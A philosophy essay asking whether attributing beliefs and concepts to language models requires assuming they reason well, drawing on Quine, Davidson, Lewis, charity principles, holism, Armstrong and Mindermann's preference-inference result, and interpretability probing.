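# Does attributing beliefs and concepts to a language model require assuming that it reasons well?

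## What it means to attribute content, and three ways to read an error

People often describe language models the way they describe each other, saying that a model believes Paris is the capital of France or knows what "plus" means. To say such things is to attribute content to the model, that is, to hold that its states are about something and can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a system for such attributions to be correct. On one old and influential view, the system must reason fairly well. That view is hardest to maintain when a system makes a mistake, because the same mistake can look like a false belief, an odd use of a word, or a breakdown.

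Suppose a hypothetical system compares decimal numbers. It wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9 and 3.125 above 3.8, but then correctly ranks 5.7 above 5.2. This example is not meant to describe any current model.

The system may mean what everyone else means by "larger" but have a false belief about decimals, for instance that the digits after the point form a separate whole number, so that 11 is larger than 9 and 125 is larger than 8. Or it may be ordering software versions, where 9.11 comes out after 9.9. In that case all of its answers are right, and the listener was wrong to take "larger" in the arithmetical sense. Or the system may understand decimals, but something interferes and produces the wrong answer in some cases, such as a strong association between "9.11" and dates or software releases. The pair 5.2 and 5.7 doesn't help us decide between these readings, because 5.7 comes after 5.2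 in both arithmetic and version order. To decide, we need to ask more questions or look inside the system, and we also need some view of what it is to have one content rather than another.

### Belief, content and the possibility of error

In their encyclopedia entry *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". People can believe something without thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. What the believer regards as true is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Desire is also an attitude toward propositions, so one person can believe that it will rain while another wants it to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person who believes something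 false has made a mistake, while a person whose desire goes unmet has not made a mistake in the same way.

On one standard view, propositions are made up of concepts, such as *cat*, *plus* and *larger than*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting an AI system requires more than finding out which concepts are active in it. A system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because the system might have it as a goal, a belief, or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

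The content of a belief, concept or sentence is what it is about and what it says. The content of a belief settles when the belief is true, and the content of a concept settles what the concept applies to. On one reading of the decimals case, the system has a false belief, and on another it is ordering versions. These readings give the word "larger" different contents. Content is determinate when there is a fact about which of several rival readings is right, but there may not always be such a fact.

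Specifying the content of a state or a word is different from explaining why it has that content, which is the task of metasemantics. In Chalmers's example, semantics assigns addition to "+" as its meaning, while a metasemantic theory might explain that meaning by the way a community uses the sign.

Any theory of content has to allow for error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the stock example of a frog with a neural state that flies trigger and bees occasionally trigger too. If a state is about whatever causes it, the frog's state is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong, even when it snaps at a bee. But a state that cannot be wrong is only an effect of its causes and does not represent anything. Many theories therefore appeal to function. They hold that the state is about flies because evolution or learning selected it for detecting flies,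 so when a bee triggers it, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly.

The same problem arises in interpreting the decimals answers. For any list of answers, one can make up a relation that renders all of them correct, if necessary by writing in the exceptions one at a time. So the existence of a reading on which the system is always right is no evidence for that reading. Version order is a better reading than a made-up relation because people really use it and because it determines an answer for pairs the system has not yet seen.

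Chalmers suggests that when an AI system stably gives the same wrong answer, this points to a false belief, and that when its answer shifts with the wording of the question, it may have no stable belief on the matter. This is reasonable, since stability does count against random slips. But it doesn't count against the version-number reading or a steady source of interference, because either would also produce stable answers.

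### How we find out, and what makes it so

A neighbour's umbrella and her remarks about the sky help us tell whether she believes it is going to rain. But the umbrella may not be part of what makes it true that she believes it. Philosophers generally accept that acting as though something were the case is good evidence of believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about whether being disposed to act that way is all there is to believing or only an outward sign of it.

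The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because philosophers often discuss the second through a story about the first. In this story, known as radical interpretation, an interpreter works out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the subject's mind. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines doing this for a man called Karl, given every physical fact about him, but warns the reader not to take the task literally. His question about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them. The all-knowing interpreter is an optional way of dramatizing that question.

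The distinction matters for the rationality constraint, the claim that under a correct attribution of content, the subject must reason sufficiently well. The constraint can be read as a methodological rule for interpreters who want to attribute content correctly, or as a claim about what belief is. On the second reading, states that are not related in a roughly rational way are not beliefs.

An argument for the rule of method does not establish the claim about belief. Suppose an archaeologist is deciphering clay ledgers in an unknown numeral system. It is reasonable for her to assume that the totals are mostly correct, since people who keep ledgers can usually add, and the assumption narrows down what each sign could stand for. This does not show that the signs stand for the numbers they do *because* the totals are correct. A clerk who was hopeless at addition would still have written a seven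 when he wrote the sign for seven, though his mistakes would make the ledgers harder to decipher. Someone may reply that if no total in any ledger anywhere were correct, it would be hard to see what made the signs numerals in the first place. That may be true, but it is a separate argument, and the archaeologist's success does not support it.

The inference does work in the opposite direction. If reasoning fairly well is part of having beliefs, then an interpreter who ignores this will make mistakes. Interpretationists nearly merge the two questions. They hold that having a belief consists in being best interpreted as having it, so on their view the standards of good interpretation also determine which beliefs a subject has. But this too is a thesis about the nature of belief, and it cannot be defended by citing how interpreters usually work.

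*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) finds in Lewis a direct argument for tying belief to rationality. We get our concept of belief from everyday psychology, which treats people as acting more or less sensibly given what they think and want, so anything we call a belief must more or less fit that picture. This argument does not rely on what is convenient for interpreters. Its conclusion is also weaker than critics often suppose. Elliott stresses that Lewis required only approximate rationality, with plenty of room for error, and applied the requirement to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires. One mistaken comparison of decimals would not come close to violating it.

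The two versions of the constraint have different consequences for a language model that reasons badly. Much of the justification for the rule of method is that most people reason passably, and we have to find out whether a given model does too. If it doesn't, the interpreter loses a useful shortcut and has to rely on other evidence. But if the claim about the nature of belief is true, a model that reasoned badly enough across the board would have no beliefs to discover.

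### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. Nobody writes down the rules it is to follow. As Millière and Buckner explain, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, so that the network gets better at a single task on a large body of text. The task is to predict what comes next. The network works with tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words (a numeral such as 9.11 may well arrive in pieces), and for each position it computes

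P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To write a passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Most current models are transformers, which revise these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens at each layer. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the class. The values that the network computes for a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. According to Chalmers, a judgment that a system is making now would show up in its activations,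 while a standing belief, like the sleeper's belief about Paris, would lie in its weights.

This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, first on sample exchanges and then on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also train many of the strongest models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

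Training a system to predict tokens doesn't rule out its having beliefs about numbers or anything else. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and so cannot have beliefs. This inference overlooks the later training, and it mistakes the task that shaped the system for a full description of what the system does. But avoiding the fallacy leaves the question open, because a network could do more than predict tokens and still have no beliefs.

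### What an interpreter has to go on

The most accessible evidence is what the model writes. Using it well requires cognitive science's distinction between competence, what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A model can answer correctly because it met the question in training or picked up on a superficial cue, and it can answer wrongly because something unrelated to the ability interfered. The invented system's success with 5.2 and 5.7 therefore shows little about its grasp of decimals, and its failure with 9.11 and 9.9 does not show that it lacks that grasp. Written-out steps do not settle the matter either. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the logical validity of such steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

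A language model generates each written answer from a set of probabilities. A model that gives "9.11" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 may print the same answer, and an interpreter would like to be able to tell them apart. But 0.99 is the probability of a token, so it is not necessarily the second model's confidence in the proposition that 9.11 is larger. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that nobody has a sound way to infer a model's confidence in a proposition from its token probabilities.

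Researchers can also examine the activations. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some feature from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers remove or alter the information and see whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner describe how this could help diagnose an error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activations towards "singular" makes the model write the right verb, there is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, rather than representing it correctly and making a mistake later. However, the test presupposes an account of what the internal state is supposed to represent.

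The training history also matters, namely what the text contained and which answers the later training rewarded. On theories that tie content to function, selection during training helps determine what a state is about.

Together, this is far more than anyone has ever known about a human subject. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person, Karl. Chalmers observes that we can come close to knowing the corresponding facts about an AI system, since we can record the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs and run it again under different conditions. Well-informed people still disagree about what such systems believe. More data will settle some of these disputes, but others persist because people disagree about which facts give a state its content, and so about what the data are evidence for.

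We can attribute content to a language model without deciding whether it is conscious. On the usual theories, a state's content depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, and the history that shaped it, all of which we can investigate without settling the question of consciousness. Some philosophers hold that genuine belief requires consciousness, or a mind in some other demanding sense. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using "generalized propositional attitudes", which cover anything that represents how things are or aims at how they should be. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. If its sensor is faulty, it can represent the temperature wrongly, and we can identify that error without a theory of consciousness.

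## The argument that interpretation must find its subject rational

The rationality constraint began as advice to translators. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. Once she thinks she knows his words for yes and no, she can point at other things, ask "Gavagai?" and note whether he assents. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine allowed her no other evidence because he thought observable behaviour shows all there is to meaning.

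Now suppose that her dictionary translates the speaker as agreeing that the rabbit is on the grass and is not on the grass. Quine advises her to blame the dictionary. He held that an "interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation" (quoted in Labinaz, *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*). This is a sensible judgment about probability, so it leaves open that the speaker really does believe a contradiction.

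Quine also didn't think that this kind of charity makes one translation true and its rivals false. An undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so every "yes" that supports "rabbit" supports "undetached rabbit part" equally well. The linguist will choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, but Quine thought there was no further fact about which translation is correct. His student Donald Davidson made the much stronger claim that a speaker has to be largely rational to have thoughts at all.

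### What the interpreter knows and what she must work out

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson's interpreter also has only behaviour to go on, but he assumes that she can tell from it which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. She might notice that a man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. From many such observations she must work out both what his sentences mean and what he believes. Her account of the meanings should yield, for every sentence of his language, a statement like this one:

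"Es regnet" is true in his language if and only if it is raining.

She must derive all these statements from a limited set of rules about words and how they combine, so a guess about one word affects how she interprets every sentence that contains it.

*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, describes the circle the interpreter is in. To find out what a speaker's sentences mean, she needs to know what he believes, and to find out what he believes, she needs to know what his sentences mean. Davidson breaks the circle by having her first assume that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings. She works out provisional meanings on that basis, then corrects both the meanings and the beliefs she attributed to him.

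In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig distinguishes two assumptions, using names that Davidson later adopted. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational in thought and action. The principle of correspondence requires her to find his beliefs about his environment largely true. A person deceived by an evil demon about everything around him could satisfy coherence but fail correspondence.

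Lewis gives his interpreter far more, namely all the physical facts about Karl, including how he would have moved in other circumstances. From these she must work out Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the conditions under which his sentences are true. Davidson's problem is part of this one. Lewis suspected that it has no determinate solution by itself, because it leaves out most of what Karl does when he isn't talking. He preferred to work out the beliefs and desires first, treating speech like any other behaviour, and then use them to find the meanings.

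In that first stage, two of Lewis's constraints largely determine which beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl. The first is that Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including the mistakes we would have made. The second is that his beliefs and desires should give him good reason to move as he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have the highest expected utility of his options, which means the highest value to him when each possible outcome is weighted by how likely he thinks it is. Lewis holds that both constraints are part of the everyday psychology that gives us our concepts of belief and desire.

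Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how we predict behavior. To use Ludwig's example, nobody could work out from physics where a colleague's body will be at noon tomorrow, but it is easy if you know that she intends to keep a lunch appointment. Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. You decide what beliefs and goals the thing ought to have in its position, work out what it would be rational to do given them, and predict that it will do that. In a 1971 paper whose main example was a chess-playing computer, he concluded that to assume something has beliefs and goals is to assume that it is rational. Labinaz reads him as an instrumentalist, for whom beliefs are useful for prediction and need not correspond to anything in the head.

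### The argument in five steps

None of these philosophers sets the argument out in quite this form, but most of its parts come from Davidson and Lewis:

1. When a speaker assents to a sentence, this results jointly from what the words mean and what the speaker believes.
2. So a record of assents fits many different pairs of meanings and beliefs.
3. Only an assumption about how beliefs relate to evidence, to each other and to action can narrow down the pairs.
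4. A belief is the belief it is because of its place among other beliefs.
5. So a subject whose states form no rational pattern has no determinate beliefs.

The first step is true but incomplete, because other things affect assent too. A guest who says that the soup is delicious may only be being polite. Ludwig notes that Davidson is idealizing here, and Lewis makes an explicit exception for speakers with a reason to deceive. These extra causes of assent don't damage the argument, because each one adds an unknown, which makes the second step easier to accept. The argument would have a problem if a system's "yes" had nothing to do with any belief. A parrot that says "yes" doesn't hold anything true by saying it, and an interpreter who reads a language model's "yes" as assent has already assumed that the model is not like the parrot.

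Davidson illustrates the second step with a woman who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. If she also calls grass "blue", the first reading becomes much more plausible. The second becomes sillier as we add a false belief about grass and then another about limes, but it never contradicts anything she says. Further evidence counts against it only if we limit how much error we are willing to attribute.

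Even with such a limit, more than one interpretation may fit equally well. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless, like being able to give a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison suits some cases. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. The comparison suits the emeralds less well, because whether the woman has made a mistake depends on which reading we choose, while whether water is boiling doesn't depend on the temperature scale. Lewis, by contrast, said that if someone proved to him that two different sets of beliefs and desires both satisfied every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

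### The same problem with preferences

In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson drew a parallel with decision theory. A choice depends on both what a person wants and how likely she thinks the outcomes are, just as an assent depends on both meaning and belief. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove a result about a closely related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer someone's preferences from her behaviour. The unknowns are what she wants and how well she pursues it.

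They describe the person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, gives the action she takes in each situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

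p(R) = π.

The observer knows the whole policy, so there is nothing more to learn from watching her. He has to find p and R.

Take the smallest possible case. Ana can have tea or coffee, and she takes tea. At least three accounts of her fit.

| Account of Ana | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the drink with the lower reward |
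| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever the rewards are |

Each account predicts tea, but they differ on what would please her. A helper who believes the first will bring her tea, and one who believes the second will bring her coffee. A helper who believes the third will think it doesn't matter what he brings.

Ana's behaviour alone, however many situations we watch her in, can't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless.

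It is natural to answer that the anti-rational and indifferent accounts are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Call this length K. Any program that specifies some compatible planner and reward can also produce Ana's policy, by applying one to the other. A few more lines then turn the policy into the indifferent account, by defining a planner that always outputs that policy and setting every reward to zero. So for every compatible pair,

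K(indifferent account) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant that covers the extra lines. The same trick produces a crude rational account, on which Ana gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational mirror image of that account. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest account there could be.

They also prove a more damaging result. If we take any account of Ana, including the correct one, and reverse both the rewards and the way she responds to them, the new account fits equally well. It is also about as simple, because reversing the signs takes very little code. We therefore cannot determine whether Ana wants something or its opposite by preferring the simpler account.

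These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express the basic operations briefly. Without this assumption, one could rig a language so that the sensible account of Ana has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a human being is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that the sensible account would need a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, and the result about reversed preferences does not depend on it.

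This result supports the claim, in the third step of the argument, that behaviour is not enough and the interpreter needs some assumption about how a subject gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. But the result does not show that the assumption has to be one of *rationality*. Assuming that Ana always takes the drink she likes less would narrow down her preferences just as effectively, so the reason for assuming that she takes the one she likes more has to come from somewhere else.

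On Lewis's view, the anti-rational account fails to describe Ana's desires at all, because a state that never moves her towards coffee under any conditions is not a desire for coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs can't settle whether he is right, because they assume that Ana has some true reward function and ask only whether an observer could find it, while Lewis asks what would make it true that she has that one.

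### Looking inside

Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour, and so does the observer in the proofs. The need to assume rationality may come from that restriction, and might disappear if we could see how the system works. Chalmers points out that philosophers have gradually abandoned interpretation from behaviour alone. The objection matters more for AI systems, because we can record their internal states.

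Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the idea in an appendix, using a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell which is right if we could read the program in her head. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below one half, she wants to flatter him.

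So internal evidence can decide between accounts that fit the behaviour equally well. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents it. Nobody has labelled the states of a brain or a neural network, so we would first have to solve our original problem of finding out what they represent.

Suppose we find that Ana stores a 1 for tea and a 0 for coffee and takes whichever drink has the higher number. If we swap the numbers, she takes coffee. That refutes the indifferent account, on which the numbers should make no difference. It doesn't refute the anti-rational account, because we can still say that each number measures how much she *dislikes* the drink and that she perversely takes the one she dislikes more. However we change the numbers, this account predicts the same choices as one on which they measure how much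 she wants each drink. To reject it, we have to assume that a number which reliably leads her to take a drink counts as wanting it. This is a modest assumption about how desire relates to action.

Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece there. Chalmers counts this as better evidence of representation than the correlation alone. It is better because we expect a system to play according to how it represents the board, so this evidence too depends on expecting representations to guide action sensibly.

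An objector can appeal to theories on which a state is about black pieces because it carried information about black pieces during training, whether or not the system then uses that information sensibly. If such a theory is correct, internal evidence and training history could fix content without any assumption about rationality, and the word "only" in the third step is wrong. Chalmers observes that information works well as a basis for the content of perception but less well for abstract concepts, such as addition. This objection may therefore be least useful for a word like "plus".

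### A rule for interpreters, or a fact about belief?

Even if interpreters must assume that their subject is rational, the assumption may be only a rule of method, like an archaeologist's assumption that ancient clerks could add. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, finds a persistent bias in Davidson's work toward drawing conclusions about the mind from considerations about language and interpretation.

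Davidson had an argument for going further. Ludwig reconstructs it for the principle of correspondence and compares it with an old argument that nature must be uniform, because we can learn about the future from the past and couldn't do so otherwise. As Hume saw, this begs the question, since we have no independent assurance that we can learn about the future this way. Davidson's argument has the same form: an interpreter can understand any speaker from public evidence, and she couldn't do so unless speakers' beliefs about their surroundings were mostly true, so those beliefs are mostly true. To avoid begging the question, he needs to know in advance that every speaker is interpretable. He thought he did, because a language is by its nature something people use to communicate, and they have only public evidence of what others mean.

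Ludwig replies that this is not enough. Language can be a means of communication as long as *some* interpreters can understand a speaker, for example those who already share most of his beliefs and can express much the same things. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any interpreter could understand any speaker in any circumstances, which doesn't follow. We also manage to understand each other without the principle, because we know that other people have minds and bodies like ours and live in similar surroundings. This seems right, and it leaves correspondence unproven. An interpreter of a language model can rely much less on such similarities, which makes her job harder but isn't evidence that the model's beliefs must be true.

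The principle of coherence is in a better position because Lewis rests it on what we mean by "belief", and Ludwig on what it is to be an agent, rather than on what interpreters need. Ludwig asks us to imagine someone's attitudes gradually becoming less coherent, and he expects that we will grow less willing to call the result an agent. This argument is about the nature of belief, so the objection that it offers only a rule of method doesn't apply. But it relies on our sense of when the words "agent" and "belief" apply. A philosopher who thinks that content comes from causes or from selection can reply that our everyday use of these words shows only how we normally recognize believers.

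### Whether one belief needs others

The fourth step is usually called holism. Ludwig's example, which follows Davidson, is the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not say that a woman believes this unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers have space inside them, and much else. If she said this but denied that anything was in the drawer, we would wonder what she meant by "gun" or "in".

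Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They granted for the sake of argument that nobody can have just one belief. But it doesn't follow that a believer needs any particular other beliefs, still less that all her beliefs help determine the content of each. You can't be a sibling unless someone else is one too, but it doesn't follow that your being a sibling depends on everyone in your family. To get from "some" to "all", they argued, a holist has to claim that there is no principled line between the beliefs that fix a concept and those that merely use it. If all of them do count, then two people who disagree about anything will not share a single belief, which would make it hard to see how they could be disagreeing.

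A holist can take a weaker view. Davidson required only that someone who thinks about guns have a great many connected beliefs, and he never listed which ones. Two people can then share the belief about the drawer while disagreeing about a lot else, as long as their beliefs overlap enough. This answers the worry about disagreement reasonably well, though it doesn't specify how much overlap is enough.

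But the weaker view supports less of the conclusion, because a large network of beliefs need not be rational. Ludwig concedes that a minimal level of coherence doesn't by itself rule out many inconsistent beliefs or mostly inept reasoning. He does link having concepts to reasoning well, on the grounds that we don't credit people with a concept if they can't recognize the simplest inferences that depend on it. Someone who never saw that if a gun is in the drawer, then something is in the drawer, would lack the concepts involved. That seems plausible for the simplest inferences, and it makes some minimum of good reasoning part of having a concept. But it gives no reason to expect someone who has a concept to be good at longer or harder inferences.

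Davidson concluded from holism that creatures without language have no beliefs. Suppose a dog barks up an oak after a cat. Nothing the dog could do would settle whether it thinks that a cat went up the oak or that a furry animal went up the tall thing, and Davidson inferred that it has no such belief at all. Ludwig doubts that the argument is conclusive, and most philosophers hold that animals can think. One could equally well say that the dog has a belief whose content is coarser than any of our sentences. The belief would then be about the tree, but there would be no fact about whether the dog thinks of it as an oak.

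### From no pattern to no beliefs

The dog's case also bears on the last step. Content can be determinate in some respects and not in others, so a subject need not have either fully determinate beliefs or none. Lewis allowed that when no account of a person fits all the constraints perfectly, several imperfect ones may fit about equally well, and he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The thief has beliefs and desires, but there may be no fact about exactly what he wants from the things he steals.

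The argument also has a logical gap. Its first three steps concern what an interpreter needs in order to choose between accounts, while the fifth concerns what facts there are for an account to get right. Connecting them requires the assumption that whatever makes an account the best one also makes it true. Interpretationists accept this assumption, so the argument works for them if the best account must be a rationalizing one. Their opponents can grant all the interpreter's difficulties and still reply that a subject with no rational pattern may have determinate beliefs that nobody can discover. The fourth step was meant to close this gap by making the pattern part of what each belief is, but its weaker form establishes only that beliefs require a modest amount of coherence.

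Lewis later loosened the link further. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he admitted that he had put his question too individualistically. It would have been the right question if Karl were unique, but there are others of his kind. If what a state does in them can help settle what it is in Karl, then a badly deranged Karl could still have beliefs, because states like his guide most people sensibly. The rational pattern would then have to exist among his kind, though not necessarily in him. For a language model, it is hard to say who the others would be. They might be other networks trained in the same way, or the people whose writing it learned from.

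## Which standard of good reasoning an interpreter should use

An interpreter who accepts the rationality constraint still has to decide what counts as doing well. Davidson wanted her to find the subject mostly right and mostly consistent, while Lewis wanted her to find that Karl believes roughly what we would have believed with his evidence. These demands can lead to different accounts of the same person. Philosophers have defended at least five standards for choosing between interpretations:

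- Truth: choose the interpretation on which the subject has the most true beliefs.
- Coherence: choose the one on which her beliefs are consistent, change with her evidence as probability theory requires, and combine with her desires to recommend what she does.
- Humanity: attribute the beliefs and desires that we would have had in her place.
- Knowledge: choose the one on which the most of her judgments are knowledge.
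- Reasons: choose the one on which her beliefs, desires and actions best respond to the reasons she has.

### Charles and Caesar

The phrase "principle of charity" originally named the truth standard. Neil Wilson introduced it in the late 1950s with the example of Charles, who makes five assertions about someone he calls "Caesar". Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) and was married to Boadicea. Boadicea was a British queen who lived about a century after Julius Caesar, and her husband was King Prasutagus.

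If "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, the first four assertions are true and the fifth is false. If it refers to Prasutagus, only the fifth is true. Wilson's rule is to choose whoever makes the most assertions true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about Caesar's marriage. The rule allows speakers to have some false beliefs, and it gives an interpreter a way to tell a false belief about one man from a true belief about another.

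An interpreter cannot simply maximise the number of true commitments a subject has, because commitments are endless. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, points out that anyone who thinks John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on. Jackman therefore weights commitments instead of counting them. One commitment weighs more than another if the subject would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of them was false. The interpreter must also choose meanings for all the subject's words together.

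Giving more weight to the beliefs a person is more reluctant to give up helps an interpreter recognize everyday mistakes. Suppose a man feels drips from an air conditioner and says "It's raining". He would be right if "rain" covered such drips. But he would take back the remark before he gave up his belief that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, so the interpreter should give "rain" its usual meaning and conclude that he made a mistake.

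An interpretation can make as many of someone's beliefs true as possible without making most of them true. Jackman imagines someone with fifteen beliefs about Aristotle. Seven are true of one man, and no more than six are true of anyone else. By Wilson's rule she is thinking of that man, even though eight of her beliefs about him are false. Even if Davidson was right that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, that is no reason to prefer the interpretation with the most true beliefs over another that makes most of the subject's beliefs true.

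Wilson's rule therefore needs its own defence, and Jackman offers one. When a person notices that two of her beliefs conflict, she gives up the one she holds less firmly and keeps treating the other as true. In effect, she interprets her own words so that her firmest commitments are true, and an interpreter who wants to capture her point of view should do the same. The argument is reasonable for people who settle such conflicts in a stable way. But Jackman accepts that someone might keep belief A over B, B over C and C over A, and that there may then be no fact about how much weight each belief has.

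### Truths the subject could not have known

Wilson's rule ignores how the subject came by her beliefs. Suppose Tomas looks into the sugar jar, which his flatmate has secretly filled with salt, and says "There's *zun* in the jar" to an interpreter who has never heard the word. Translating "zun" as "salt" would make him right, but he had no way of knowing about the switch, so it would credit him with a belief he could have only by luck. The interpreter should translate it as "sugar", even though that makes him wrong.

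Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), gives this result. The interpreter assumes that Tomas's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as hers are, and concludes that in his kitchen she would have thought the jar held sugar. The reasons standard gives the same result, because the jar and his past experience of it give Tomas good reason to expect sugar. The knowledge standard doesn't decide the matter, because he doesn't know what is in the jar on either reading. Coherence doesn't decide it either, because he could coherently believe either thing with suitable background beliefs.

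Someone who defends truth as the standard can reply that the interpreter should wait for more evidence. Once she has heard Tomas say "zun" in cafés and bakeries, translating it as "sugar" will make more of his remarks true. This is a fair reply. The example shows only that Wilson's rule gives the wrong interpretation of the single remark, and with more evidence the rule may well lead her to the right translation of "zun".

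The principle of humanity also lets an interpreter attribute foolishness, provided it is a kind we recognise in ourselves. For example, a gambler might say that a roulette wheel has no memory, but double his bet on black after six reds because it is "due". An interpreter who maximises coherence will try to remove the conflict, perhaps by giving "no memory" an unusual meaning, whereas one who follows Grandy can give both remarks their ordinary meaning because she has felt the same temptation.

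McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues against Davidson's kind of charity. If interpreters had to treat people as mostly right, he says, nobody could be mostly wrong about the external world or other minds, and the traditional sceptical worries wouldn't arise. He finds this absurd and concludes that interpreters don't need charity. He thinks they should first work out what the subject perceives, and only then what she believes and means.

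Davidson accepts the consequence. He thought that charity gave him an argument against the sceptic, as McGlynn (2012) notes in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*. Perhaps we can sensibly ask whether we are mostly wrong even though we couldn't be, just as we can sensibly ask whether there is a largest prime number even though there couldn't be one. So the fact that people have sceptical worries doesn't by itself refute Davidson. But this answers only McGinn's objection, and Davidson still needs the premise that any interpreter could understand any speaker, which Ludwig found unsupported. Wilson's rule is less vulnerable to McGinn's objection because it allows most of a person's beliefs to be false, as in the Aristotle example.

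### Knowledge in place of truth

Waiting for more evidence helps less with a pronoun, because a pronoun can refer to someone new each time it is used. In Timothy Williamson's main example, which McGlynn sets out, a man called Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's characters and life stories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and makes a long series of judgments about what "she" is like. None is true of Celia, but all happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of.

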